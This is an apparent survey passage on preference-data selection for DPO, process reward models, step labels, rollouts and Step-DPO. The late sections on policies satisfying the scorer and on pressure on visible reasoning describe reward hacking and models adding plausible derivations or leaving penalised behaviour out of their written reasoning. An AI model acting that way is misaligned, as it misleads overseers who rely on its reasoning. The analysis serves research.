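Statisticians have a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another, called importance weighting. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. For a preference pair, that gives

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\mu(y_c \mid x)\,\mu(y_r \mid x)}$$

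where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that WPO leaves out the denominator. Its weight is therefore a correct off-policy correction only if $\mu$ was uniform, giving every response the same probability, and no useful language model does that.

In the shopping problem, suppose $\mu$ adds up the prices first in 90% of its solutions and subtracts one item at a time in the other 10%, while the current policy uses each approach half the time. Suppose also that an individual solution of either kind has the same probability under the policy. Importance weighting multiplies the solutions that add first by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the others by 0.5/0.1, or 5, which restores the even split. WPO gives both kinds the same weight, so solutions that add first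 still make up 90% of the total weight instead of half.

The thought experiment behind WPO is valid, but it reproduces the policy's preferences only among the responses in the dataset, and it keeps any imbalance that $\mu$ left there.

The correct ratio requires the probabilities that $\mu$ assigned, which a developer may not have for a dataset assembled from several companies' models. The ratio can also become very large. If the policy gives each token a probability 10% higher than $\mu$ did, a pair of 100-token responses has a weight of about 190 million. Raising the ratio to a power below one makes the weights less extreme but the correction less exact. With a power of 0.1, the same pair would have a weight of about 7.

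Ackermann and colleagues apply the ratio to the reward model in two-stage training. As the policy moves away from the model that generated the pairs, they retrain the reward model on the same labels with updated weights. They report better results than PPO, DPO and WPO on summarisation and chat tasks. They also describe WPO as an improvement on DPO, so they object more to the justification for its weight than to its usefulness.

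### Wide margins or narrow ones

Two studies from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether clear or close pairs are the most useful to keep when filtering. The same question came up for active selection.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, favor clear pairs. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the model they were about to train, scored them with a separate reward model, and computed the mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (this $\mu$ is unrelated to the model above). They then picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those scoring nearest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets, each with the same kind of pair for every prompt, and trained four models on each.

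Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ usually worked best. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than with the usual pairing of the best response with the worst. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6%. When the chosen and rejected responses were this close, the training loss stopped falling early. The best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets examined but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

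Their practical recipe uses the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They use the rejected response to approximate $\mu - 2\sigma$, but the worst of five samples from a normal distribution averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. With 400 samples per prompt, the recipe scored 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best-against-worst pairs. The best earlier result was 48.2%, from a published DPO model that used only five samples per prompt, so the extra sampling added very little.

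Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, favor close pairs. For each pair in four public datasets, they used a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO to calculate the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest values and used DPO to train a different 8-billion-parameter model on them. The table gives this model's adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

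| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest-gap 10% | SDPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

SDPO, an earlier method, favours pairs with large margins, according to Qi and colleagues. It did no better than random selection here, though researchers with a competing method ran the test. On Skywork, a random tenth of the pairs beat the full dataset, so discarding 90% of the data does little harm in this setup, whichever pairs remain. Choosing the pairs with the lowest gaps scored about one point higher than random selection. That is close to the variation between Zhou and colleagues' runs, but the advantage appeared on all four datasets.

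The result was weaker for reward models. Training on all the pairs gave higher overall accuracy than training on the selected tenth on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. Filtering saves computing time, even including the time spent calculating gaps. Selecting pairs from Skywork and running DPO on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs.

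### How far the two findings conflict

The two studies use the word "margin" for different quantities.

| | Reward-model margin (*Finding the Sweet Spot*) | Implicit reward gap (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection*) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | From the model about to be trained | From fixed public datasets |
| Labels | The same reward-model scores that define the margin | People or automatic judges |
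| Meaning of a small value | The reward model rates the responses about equally | A separate DPO-trained model hardly favors the chosen response, or favors the rejected one |
| Can it be negative? | No | Yes |

A reward-model margin measures how much the two responses differ in quality, while an implicit gap measures how far a model has already learned to prefer the chosen one. Before the first update, the policy's own implicit gap is zero for every pair, including the wide-margin pairs that Xiao and colleagues recommend. A pair can therefore have a wide margin and a small implicit gap, and such pairs might well be the best ones to train on.

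The experiment by Xiao and colleagues also changes more than the margin. When the chosen response scores $\mu + 2\sigma$ and the rejected one $\mu + \sigma$, the rejected response is still better than most of what the model writes, so training pushes the model away from good behavior. The reward model is also most likely to get the order wrong when the scores are close. A close pair that a person has labeled correctly need not have either problem.

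The two studies still conflict somewhat, because Qi and colleagues calculate the gap with a model that has already learned a good deal about preferences. Its implicit reward is an estimate of quality, so many of the pairs with gaps near zero are probably near-ties, which did badly in the other study.

The negative gaps are harder to explain. Qi and colleagues justify their rule by showing that, among pairs the model ranks correctly, those with gaps near zero have the largest DPO coefficients. But their ranking starts with the most negative gaps, where the model ranks the pair opposite to its label. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared the labels in five public datasets with a reward model's rankings. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. If the rankings from Qi and colleagues' model matched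 the labels about as often, every pair in their lowest 10% would have a negative gap.

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that pairs like this lower performance and remove many of them. Their filtered mixture of the five datasets, UltraMix, also takes prompt quality and task type into account, because they found no single signal was enough. It is 30% smaller than the best of the five and, by their account, beats it on the main benchmarks. This result contradicts the lowest-gap rule more directly than the work on reward margins does. Both findings could be right if the disputed labels were mostly correct in one case and mostly mistaken in the other, but someone would have to check the disputed pairs by hand.

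### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, take another approach. They keep the middle of the range and find it separately for each model. They began by estimating each training pair's influence, which is how much an update on that pair would help with a separate validation set. The estimate is the inner product of the pair's gradient and the average gradient over the validation pairs. It is positive when the two gradients would change the weights in similar directions.

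They split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The low-influence pairs made the models worse at ranking new pairs. The middle third improved them steadily. With the high-influence third, the average margin on new pairs kept growing while the loss first fell and then rose. This can happen when a few margins grow very large at the expense of the others. For example, two pairs with margins of 1 each have an average margin of 1 and an average loss of 0.31, while two pairs with margins of 6 and −2 have an average margin of 2 and an average loss of 1.06.

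Calculating influence for those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on one processor for a model with a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two faster measures, which took 5 minutes. One is the policy's implicit reward gap after brief training. The other is how much a pair's loss drops under a copy of the model trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range on both measures, which left 52% to 64% of the data, depending on the model. The table shows adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval prompts against each model before DPO.

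| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% in the middle range | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% outside it | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Training on the middle-range pairs beat training on the full dataset by an average of 8.8 points for Llama and 6.9 for Qwen across four benchmarks. The method needs a labeled validation set, for which Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the pairs. Even when they flipped up to 40% of the validation labels, training on the selected pairs often still did better than training on the full dataset.

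Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair which helps one model may harm another. They show that the pairs selected for different models overlap only partly, and overlap more within a family of models than between families. In addition, selecting by GPT-4 scores helped Llama but not Qwen. But different selections could work equally well. In the table, the reward-model filter, which uses the same scores for every model, achieved well over half of the middle-range method's gain for both Llama and Qwen. Much of a pair's value therefore seems to be the same for both models.

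Qi and colleagues tested more directly whether a pair's value depends on the model being trained. They selected a tenth of Skywork using gaps from each of three models and trained the same Gemma reward model on each subset. Its accuracy was 75.9% using gaps from a Llama 3 model, 75.0% using those from a Tulu 3 model, and 74.9% using Gemma's own. A random tenth gave 71.9%. If a pair's value depended heavily on the model, Gemma's own gaps should have worked best. The test covered only one dataset and one small reward model, so it doesn't rule out a stronger dependence when training policies.

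Whole datasets show a similar mixture. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each of their five datasets with identical settings and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

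The best three datasets rank in the same order for both models, although the datasets differ in size as well as quality. The programming data raised both models' scores on a programming test by about 12 points. But on a set of science questions, Llama's score fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while Qwen's rose from 59.2 to 59.6.

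## Where step labels come from, what they cost and whether they are needed

Step labels mark which steps of a response are correct and which are wrong, whereas selecting, weighting and filtering pairs treat the response as a single unit. A process reward model learns from these labels to score the steps of new solutions. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

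Step labels can come from human annotators, from a stronger model acting as judge, or from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution to see how often it leads to the right answer. Human annotation is slow and expensive, a judge model's mistakes end up in the labels, and rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which is slightly different from whether a step is correct.

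### The first comparison with human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or had to be undone before the solution could succeed. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. Under this rule, 20 − 18 = 2 in the rejected shopping solution is incorrect.

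To get the most from their budget, the researchers had annotators label solutions only for problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. They trained an outcome reward model on nearly 700,000 solutions, 96 for each of about 7,100 problems, which a program checked against the known answers.

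At test time the model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. In the table, reinforcement learning means repeatedly sampling solutions, selecting some and training the model to imitate those.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
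| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then learning from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then learning from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

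Using a reward model helped a lot, but it hardly mattered which one. The last column is also imprecise. The 3.5% would be 0.5% if a flaw counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.5% if one rater were enough. The process reward model started from the outcome reward model's weights, so the comparison shows only what 9,856 step labels added to a model already trained on outcomes.

The outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset. In school arithmetic, wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict the outcome.

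### Eighty times as many labels

The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4 and the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. Annotators labeled each step as positive, negative or neutral. They could see the final answer but not a reference solution, since one might have biased them toward a particular approach. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then checked their work regularly and removed those whose work got worse. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

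For most of the data, the annotators stopped at the first negative step. Step labels and a label for the whole solution then give the same information about a correct solution, that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, step labels also show where the first mistake is, which adds at most 3.3 bits of information in a ten-step solution. Lightman and colleagues argue that locating the mistake takes people little extra work when no answer key exists, because they can't reject a solution without finding a mistake in it.

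The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the training data, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

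These models are long out of date. Lightman and colleagues also used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their result doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from a step scorer.

### The fair outcome baseline

The two reward models had also learned from different data. The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random solutions, whereas the solutions that annotators labeled for the process reward model were mostly selected to be difficult. For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model instead of people to label solutions for small reward models, which had been pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They trained the small models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large model's labels for each step, its labels for whole solutions, and an automatic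 check of the final answer.

Step labels worked best at every dataset size, followed by the judge's whole-solution labels and then the final-answer check. The check did worst because it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the judge can often detect these.

Either the judge's verdicts or the final-answer check could arguably be the fair baseline. Lightman and colleagues prefer the judge's verdicts, since MATH arguably produces an unusual number of lucky solutions, but they let readers decide. The gap that remains over the judge's verdicts isolates the value of knowing where a mistake is. But a developer who has only an answer key can't obtain such verdicts, so the larger gap over the final-answer check is more realistic for them, although it also includes the value of catching lucky solutions.

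The test also shows how a model can add to a limited set of human labels. People labeled 75,000 solutions, and the judge trained on those labels could then label as many more as the experiments needed. Any mistakes the judge had learned would carry over to the small models.

### Labeling convincing mistakes

Most wrong solutions contain an obvious error that the reward model already detects. Lightman and colleagues therefore mainly sent annotators "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current process reward model rated highly despite their wrong final answers. As a result, only 13% of the solutions in the main phase of collection were correct. Even so, 74% of the step labels were for correct steps, because convincing solutions usually contain a run of correct steps before the first error.

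"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimated the benefit of selecting which solutions to label, using small reward models trained on a larger model's judgements. A reward model trained on one solution per problem scored 1,000 more for each problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The slopes of lines fitted to the results suggest that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. The result for the largest selected set fell slightly below its line, perhaps because the set included a fifth of all the available solutions and so was less varied.

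Selecting preference pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly gave mixed results, partly because nobody knew in advance which confident rankings were wrong. With step labels, a free check of the final answer reveals such errors before anyone pays for a label. If the answer is wrong but the process reward model rates every step highly, at least one of those ratings must be wrong. In the small-scale experiments, however, retraining the model used for selection while labels were being collected was unstable and brought no benefit.

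Lightman and colleagues think their results are consistent with the earlier ones, because in their experiments a small amount of step supervision also worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Step supervision became clearly better only as the number of step labels grew.

### Labels from rollouts

Rollouts label steps using computing time instead of human annotators. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model complete it many times, and counts how many completions reach the known answer.

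Suppose that one step leads to the right answer 60% of the time and an alternative does so 40% of the time. With $n$ completions of each, the estimated difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48}{n}}$$

If two steps have true success rates of 60% and 40%, it takes 48 completions of each for the difference to equal two standard errors. The worse step then looks better about 2% of the time. With 8 completions of each, it looks better 14% of the time and ties another 14%. Separating success rates of 55% and 45% equally well takes about 200 completions of each. Labeling every step of a ten-step solution with 48 completions per step takes 480 completions, while an outcome label takes one check of the final answer.

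More completions reduce random error, but the success rate after a step is still not the same as the step's correctness. After the mistaken 12 + 5 = 18, a model may notice the error and recover. If it recovers in 20% of completions, a rule that accepts a step when any of 8 completions succeeds will accept this wrong step 83% of the time. The same rule will reject a correct step 66% of the time if the rest of the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed.

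*Math-Shepherd* (2023) showed that automatic step labels, made without human labelers, could still be useful. Reinforcement learning with its step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model of the time, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the scores to choose among several solutions raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%. But these improvements over the starting model don't show that step scores worked better than outcome rewards would have.

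Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, later proved that when success rates are used directly as rewards, a policy that maximises their sum can fall well short of the best policy, even if the estimates are perfect. To illustrate, a solution whose chance of success starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.5, 0.8 and 1 over three steps earns a total reward of 2.3. A second solution that also rises to 0.5 and then 0.8, but restates itself for nine more steps and then gives a wrong answer, earns 8.5.

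The remedy is to reward each step for the change in the success rate, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. The changes in the first solution are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. The changes in the second add up to −0.4 because it ends in failure. For any solution, the total is the outcome minus the initial 0.4, so the best policy is the same as with outcome rewards. Jia and colleagues prove this more generally and show that a reasonably accurate estimate of the advantage is enough, provided it is accurate on the steps that other policies would take.

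Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, warns that rollouts from the same partial solution are correlated, which limits how much extra ones can help. If the correlation is $\rho$, then $W$ rollouts carry as much information as

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, which makes even 48 rollouts worth only 2. This seems too pessimistic for labeling a particular step. Completions that a program samples separately from one partial solution are independent given that partial solution. They tend to agree because they share an easy or difficult start, and the success rate is meant to measure exactly that. The formula matters more for judging a general kind of step, where new problems help more than extra rollouts on the same ones.

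### Whether outcome labels are statistically harder

The only information about correctness in rollout labels is whether final answers were right. If these labels work, outcomes must contain a good deal of information about individual steps. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset, learning from outcome labels is no harder than learning from step labels, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

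In their setting, one policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has written $n$ solutions of $H$ steps. The label on each solution is the sum of the unknown rewards for its steps, and the learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the labels. If the true reward function is among the candidates in a set $\mathcal{R}$, the resulting estimate of any other policy's average reward is off by at most about

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

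with probability at least $1-\delta$. $C_{\text{sa}}$ describes coverage. It is the largest factor by which the other policy reaches some situation and takes some step there more often than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does.

Because $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares single steps, it can be much smaller than the same ratio for whole solutions. Suppose the other policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 50 steps, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. A whole solution is then about 9,100 times as likely under that policy, but $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 1.2.

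The proof depends on different solutions passing through the same situations. Suppose the learner overestimates the first half of a solution by 1 and underestimates the second half by 1, so the total is still right. If the data also contain solutions with the same first half but other second halves, the totals for those solutions will be wrong, which reveals the error.

In language models, however, the situation is normally the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then becomes as large as the corresponding measure for whole solutions. Their theorem still holds, and methods that use step labels face the same coverage problem in the worst case, but a guarantee that may require exponentially many labels is of little help in judging which kind of label works better in practice. The guarantee becomes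 useful again if texts are grouped by meaning, so that "4 × 3 = 12" and "Four pens cost 12" lead to the same situation.

### How quickly the signal fades

Emadi groups texts in this way and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. The proof assumes that the next situation depends only on the current one, that the final situation determines whether the answer is right, and that each step blurs the differences between situations by a factor of at least $\eta < 1$. Consider two hypotheses about step $t$ that initially differ by $\Delta^2$, measured by a statistic called the chi-squared divergence. When $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1, telling them apart from final outcomes, with error rates that sum to at most $\epsilon$, takes at least

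$$n \geq \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t} \Delta^2}$$

outcomes.

For example, suppose every later step has a 10% chance of spoiling a valid partial solution and a 10% chance of repairing an invalid one. Then $\eta$ is 0.64. The table sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and compares a step that is certainly right with one that is right half the time, which makes $\Delta^2$ equal to 1.

| Steps remaining | Outcomes needed, at least | Difference in final success rate |
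|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 5.4 percentage points |
| 20 | 6,100 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 46 million | 0.007 |

How quickly the signal fades depends on the model's reliability. Suppose the model gets each later step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. With 100 steps remaining, a valid partial solution succeeds 37% of the time and an invalid one never does, so a dozen or so outcomes would usually be enough to tell them apart.

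Labels on a few steps also help, because the signal then has to last only until the next label. In the example with 40 steps remaining, three evenly spaced labels reduce the longest gap to 10 steps and the minimum number of outcomes needed from 46 million to 70. Emadi proves that even spacing minimises the worst case when every step weakens the signal equally, but the number of labels must still grow almost in proportion to the solution's length to keep the number of samples manageable.

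### How far the theorems conflict

Emadi says that the bound falls outside the earlier theorem because coverage gets exponentially worse as solutions get longer. That is true of raw text, but not necessarily of the grouped situations in the proof. One of Emadi's sufficient conditions for fading is that every situation can follow every other with probability at least $p_{\min}$. Under that condition, no policy can reach a situation more than $1/p_{\min}$ times as often as it appears in the data, however long the solution is.

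The bigger difference is that the learner must accurately estimate a policy's average reward in Jia and colleagues' theorem, but must determine whether a particular early step was right in Emadi's. The last column of the table shows why the first task can be easy while the second is impossible. When the learner can't tell a good early step from a bad one by their outcomes, the choice between them barely affects the final success rate under the current policy. Choosing the wrong step therefore hardly matters to a developer who cares only about final answers, but it may matter a lot to one who wants every step to be valid. The choice could also start to affect final answers once the policy makes fewer mistakes in later steps.

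Emadi's bound also applies only to tests that rely on final outcomes. A learner that can recognise intermediate situations could first estimate how often the last ones before the outcome lead to success, then work backwards to estimate this for earlier ones, using how often each situation follows another.

A third result concerns learners that must collect their own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which learning from outcome labels requires a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of features that determine the reward. The difficulty does not come from length, since the problem has only two steps. With step labels, known methods need only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

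| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed dataset | Fixed policy | Collected during learning |
| Goal | Estimate average reward | Judge one step | Find a good policy |
| Key assumptions | True reward among the candidates; dataset covers the steps other policies take | Each step blurs earlier differences; test uses final outcomes only | Specially constructed two-step problem |
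| Cost of using only outcomes | Polynomial in the number of steps | Exponential in the steps remaining | Exponential in the number of features |

Chen and colleagues also give an online method that learns from outcomes with a manageable number of samples when a single distribution can cover all the candidate policies. XPO does much the same for preferences. Together, the three results suggest that step labels are most valuable when solutions are long and error-prone, when the steps themselves matter, or when the data lack variety.

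### Policies that learn to satisfy the scorer

Using step scores as rewards creates a problem that doesn't arise when the scores are only used to choose among finished solutions. A process reward model learns from a fixed set of solutions, but the policy keeps changing. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, argue that difficult problems lead the policy to write unusual solutions, which the reward model often misjudges. Training then reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, and scores rise without any improvement in the reasoning.

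PROF uses step scores to choose training examples but leaves the reward to the final-answer check. The policy writes a group of solutions, which PROF divides into correct and incorrect. It keeps equal numbers of each where it can, choosing the correct solutions with the highest average step scores. For example, if 11 of 16 solutions are correct and PROF keeps 8, it takes the 4 best-scored correct ones and 4 of the 5 incorrect ones. One version picks the incorrect solutions at random, and another keeps those with the lowest scores. GRPO then trains the policy on the selected solutions with ordinary outcome rewards.

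A wrong answer can therefore never earn a positive reward, however good its steps appear. The second version also drops incorrect solutions whose steps are mostly sound, which GRPO can penalise too broadly. But training still favours high step scores to some extent, because the policy learns more often from correct solutions that the scorer rates highly.

The filter is not very precise. Ye and colleagues had Claude judge 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of those with correct answers. Discarding the half of these with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% for discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

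Averaging the step scores may be part of the reason. A ten-step solution with nine perfect steps and one score of zero averages 0.9, higher than a solution whose steps all score 0.85. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would rank the second solution higher. Still, Ye and colleagues report that PROF improved accuracy and reasoning quality, with gains almost 2% larger than those of competing methods with the same amount of compute. They tested models from 2024 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

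### Pressure on visible reasoning

The other objection is that rewarding a model's written steps can make them reveal less about how it reached its answer. Early advocates of step labels expected the opposite. Lightman and colleagues called step supervision inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues suggested that understandable steps might help people notice when a model uses deceptive methods.

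But a step scorer evaluates only the text. If a model has memorized the answer to a competition problem and writes it without a derivation, a low score might teach it to solve the problem properly. It might also teach the model to add a plausible derivation while still relying on memory, which would improve the score but make the text misleading. The risk is greater for behavior the model would be penalized for disclosing, since it can raise its score by leaving that behavior out of the text. Written reasoning is already an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answers. Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which models' explanations failed to mention what had influenced their answers.

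OpenAI stated in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning, automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model therefore gets no direct reward for making its reasoning look good, but the graders also can't correct a bad reasoning step, so the model has to learn from feedback on its answers and actions. Its reasoning may still change indirectly, because training on answers adjusts the same weights that produce the reasoning.

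The objection is weaker when the steps are the product, as in a proof or a worked solution for a student. A reader can check those steps without knowing how the model found them. A developer could therefore reward the steps of the submitted solution without scoring the chain of thought.

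## Training on preferences between single steps

A developer with step labels can train a process reward model on them, but then needs another stage to improve the policy using the model's scores. A shorter method is to use judgements about steps to build preference pairs. Each pair contains a chosen and a rejected next step for the same partial solution, and DPO can train on these pairs as usual.

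### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built such pairs in three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers, and a program keeps the solutions that end in a wrong answer. Each response starts with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", which gets the model to number its steps.
2. GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order and stops at the first error. This step becomes the rejected one.
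3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before the error. A program keeps the continuations that reach the right answer, and the first step of such a continuation becomes the chosen one.

Since a continuation can also reach the right answer by luck, GPT-4 or a person may check the chosen step too.

In the shopping problem, the wrong solution is "Four pens cost 12; 12 + 5 = 18; 20 − 18 = 2". The first error is "12 + 5 = 18", so the model starts again from "Four pens cost 12". If it then writes "12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3", the pair is "12 + 5 = 17" preferred over "12 + 5 = 18", without the last step of either solution.

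Let $s_{<k}$ be the correct steps before the error, $s_c$ the chosen step and $s_r$ the rejected one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_c \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_c \mid x, s_{<k})} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_r \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_r \mid x, s_{<k})} \right] \right)$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with the correct steps added to the prompt, so "Four pens cost 12" gets no direct penalty. The shared words "12 + 5 =" cancel, leaving only a push toward 17 and away from 18. With the $\beta$ of 0.4 that Lai and colleagues used for their smaller models, the coefficient on this push starts at 0.2.

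Such a narrow pair can still cause likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues found with one-token answers, so 17 could in principle lose probability to some other wrong number.

One published pair comes from a problem asking for the smallest positive integer equivalent to −2505 modulo 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. Because the steps use different methods, the pair also teaches the model to prefer one method over the other, even though the rejected method would have worked with correct arithmetic.

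Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 preference pairs and trained for fewer than 500 updates. For two Qwen2 models already trained to imitate 299,000 worked solutions, accuracy on the MATH test problems rose from 54.8% to 55.8% with 7 billion parameters and from 61.7% to 64.7% with 72 billion. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused ability that the method can bring out. The 72-billion-parameter chat model, which Qwen's developers had already trained further, improved less than the other model of that size, from 69.4% to 70.8%.

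With 5,000 pairs each, plain DPO scored 55.0% and Step-DPO 55.8% on the small model, and 62.5% and 64.1% on the large model. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gap for the small model could be chance. Step-DPO pairs also take more work to label, because someone has to find the first error, while plain DPO needs only a check of the final answer. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids that work in its own version of Step-DPO by taking the step labels from a process reward model.

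Xu and colleagues later tested Step-DPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MATH, the results ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.2. They present this as disappointing, but for the two models that Lai and colleagues had also tested, the gains were almost the same as in the original paper. Xu and colleagues did not test the largest model, which had gained 3 points in the original paper. On two harder sets of problems, Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of eight cases. These sets contain only 385 and 272 problems, so most of those changes are too small to interpret.

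### Errors that start at a chosen step

Step-DPO searches wrong solutions for their first error. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from a correct solution instead. It cuts the solution off after a random step and has the model continue until it produces a wrong answer. The original ending becomes the chosen text and the new ending becomes the rejected text.

To make mistakes more likely, they raise the sampling temperature, which increases the chance of drawing improbable tokens. Starting with a high temperature could produce gibberish instead of useful reasoning mistakes, so they begin at 1.1 and add 0.05 per step, up to 1.4.

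This procedure needs no judge, but it assumes that solutions with right answers contain sound steps. Lu and colleagues checked this assumption on 87 of their model's solutions and found errors in only 2 of the 369 steps. The studies of competition problems described earlier found far higher error rates, so the assumption may fail on harder material.

The method sets the earliest point where an error can begin, but the error may begin later. If the program cuts the shopping solution after "4 × 3 = 12", the new ending might be "12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 4", which puts a correct addition in the rejected text. The chosen text starts with the same addition, so the two cancel here, but they would not if the model worded the addition differently.

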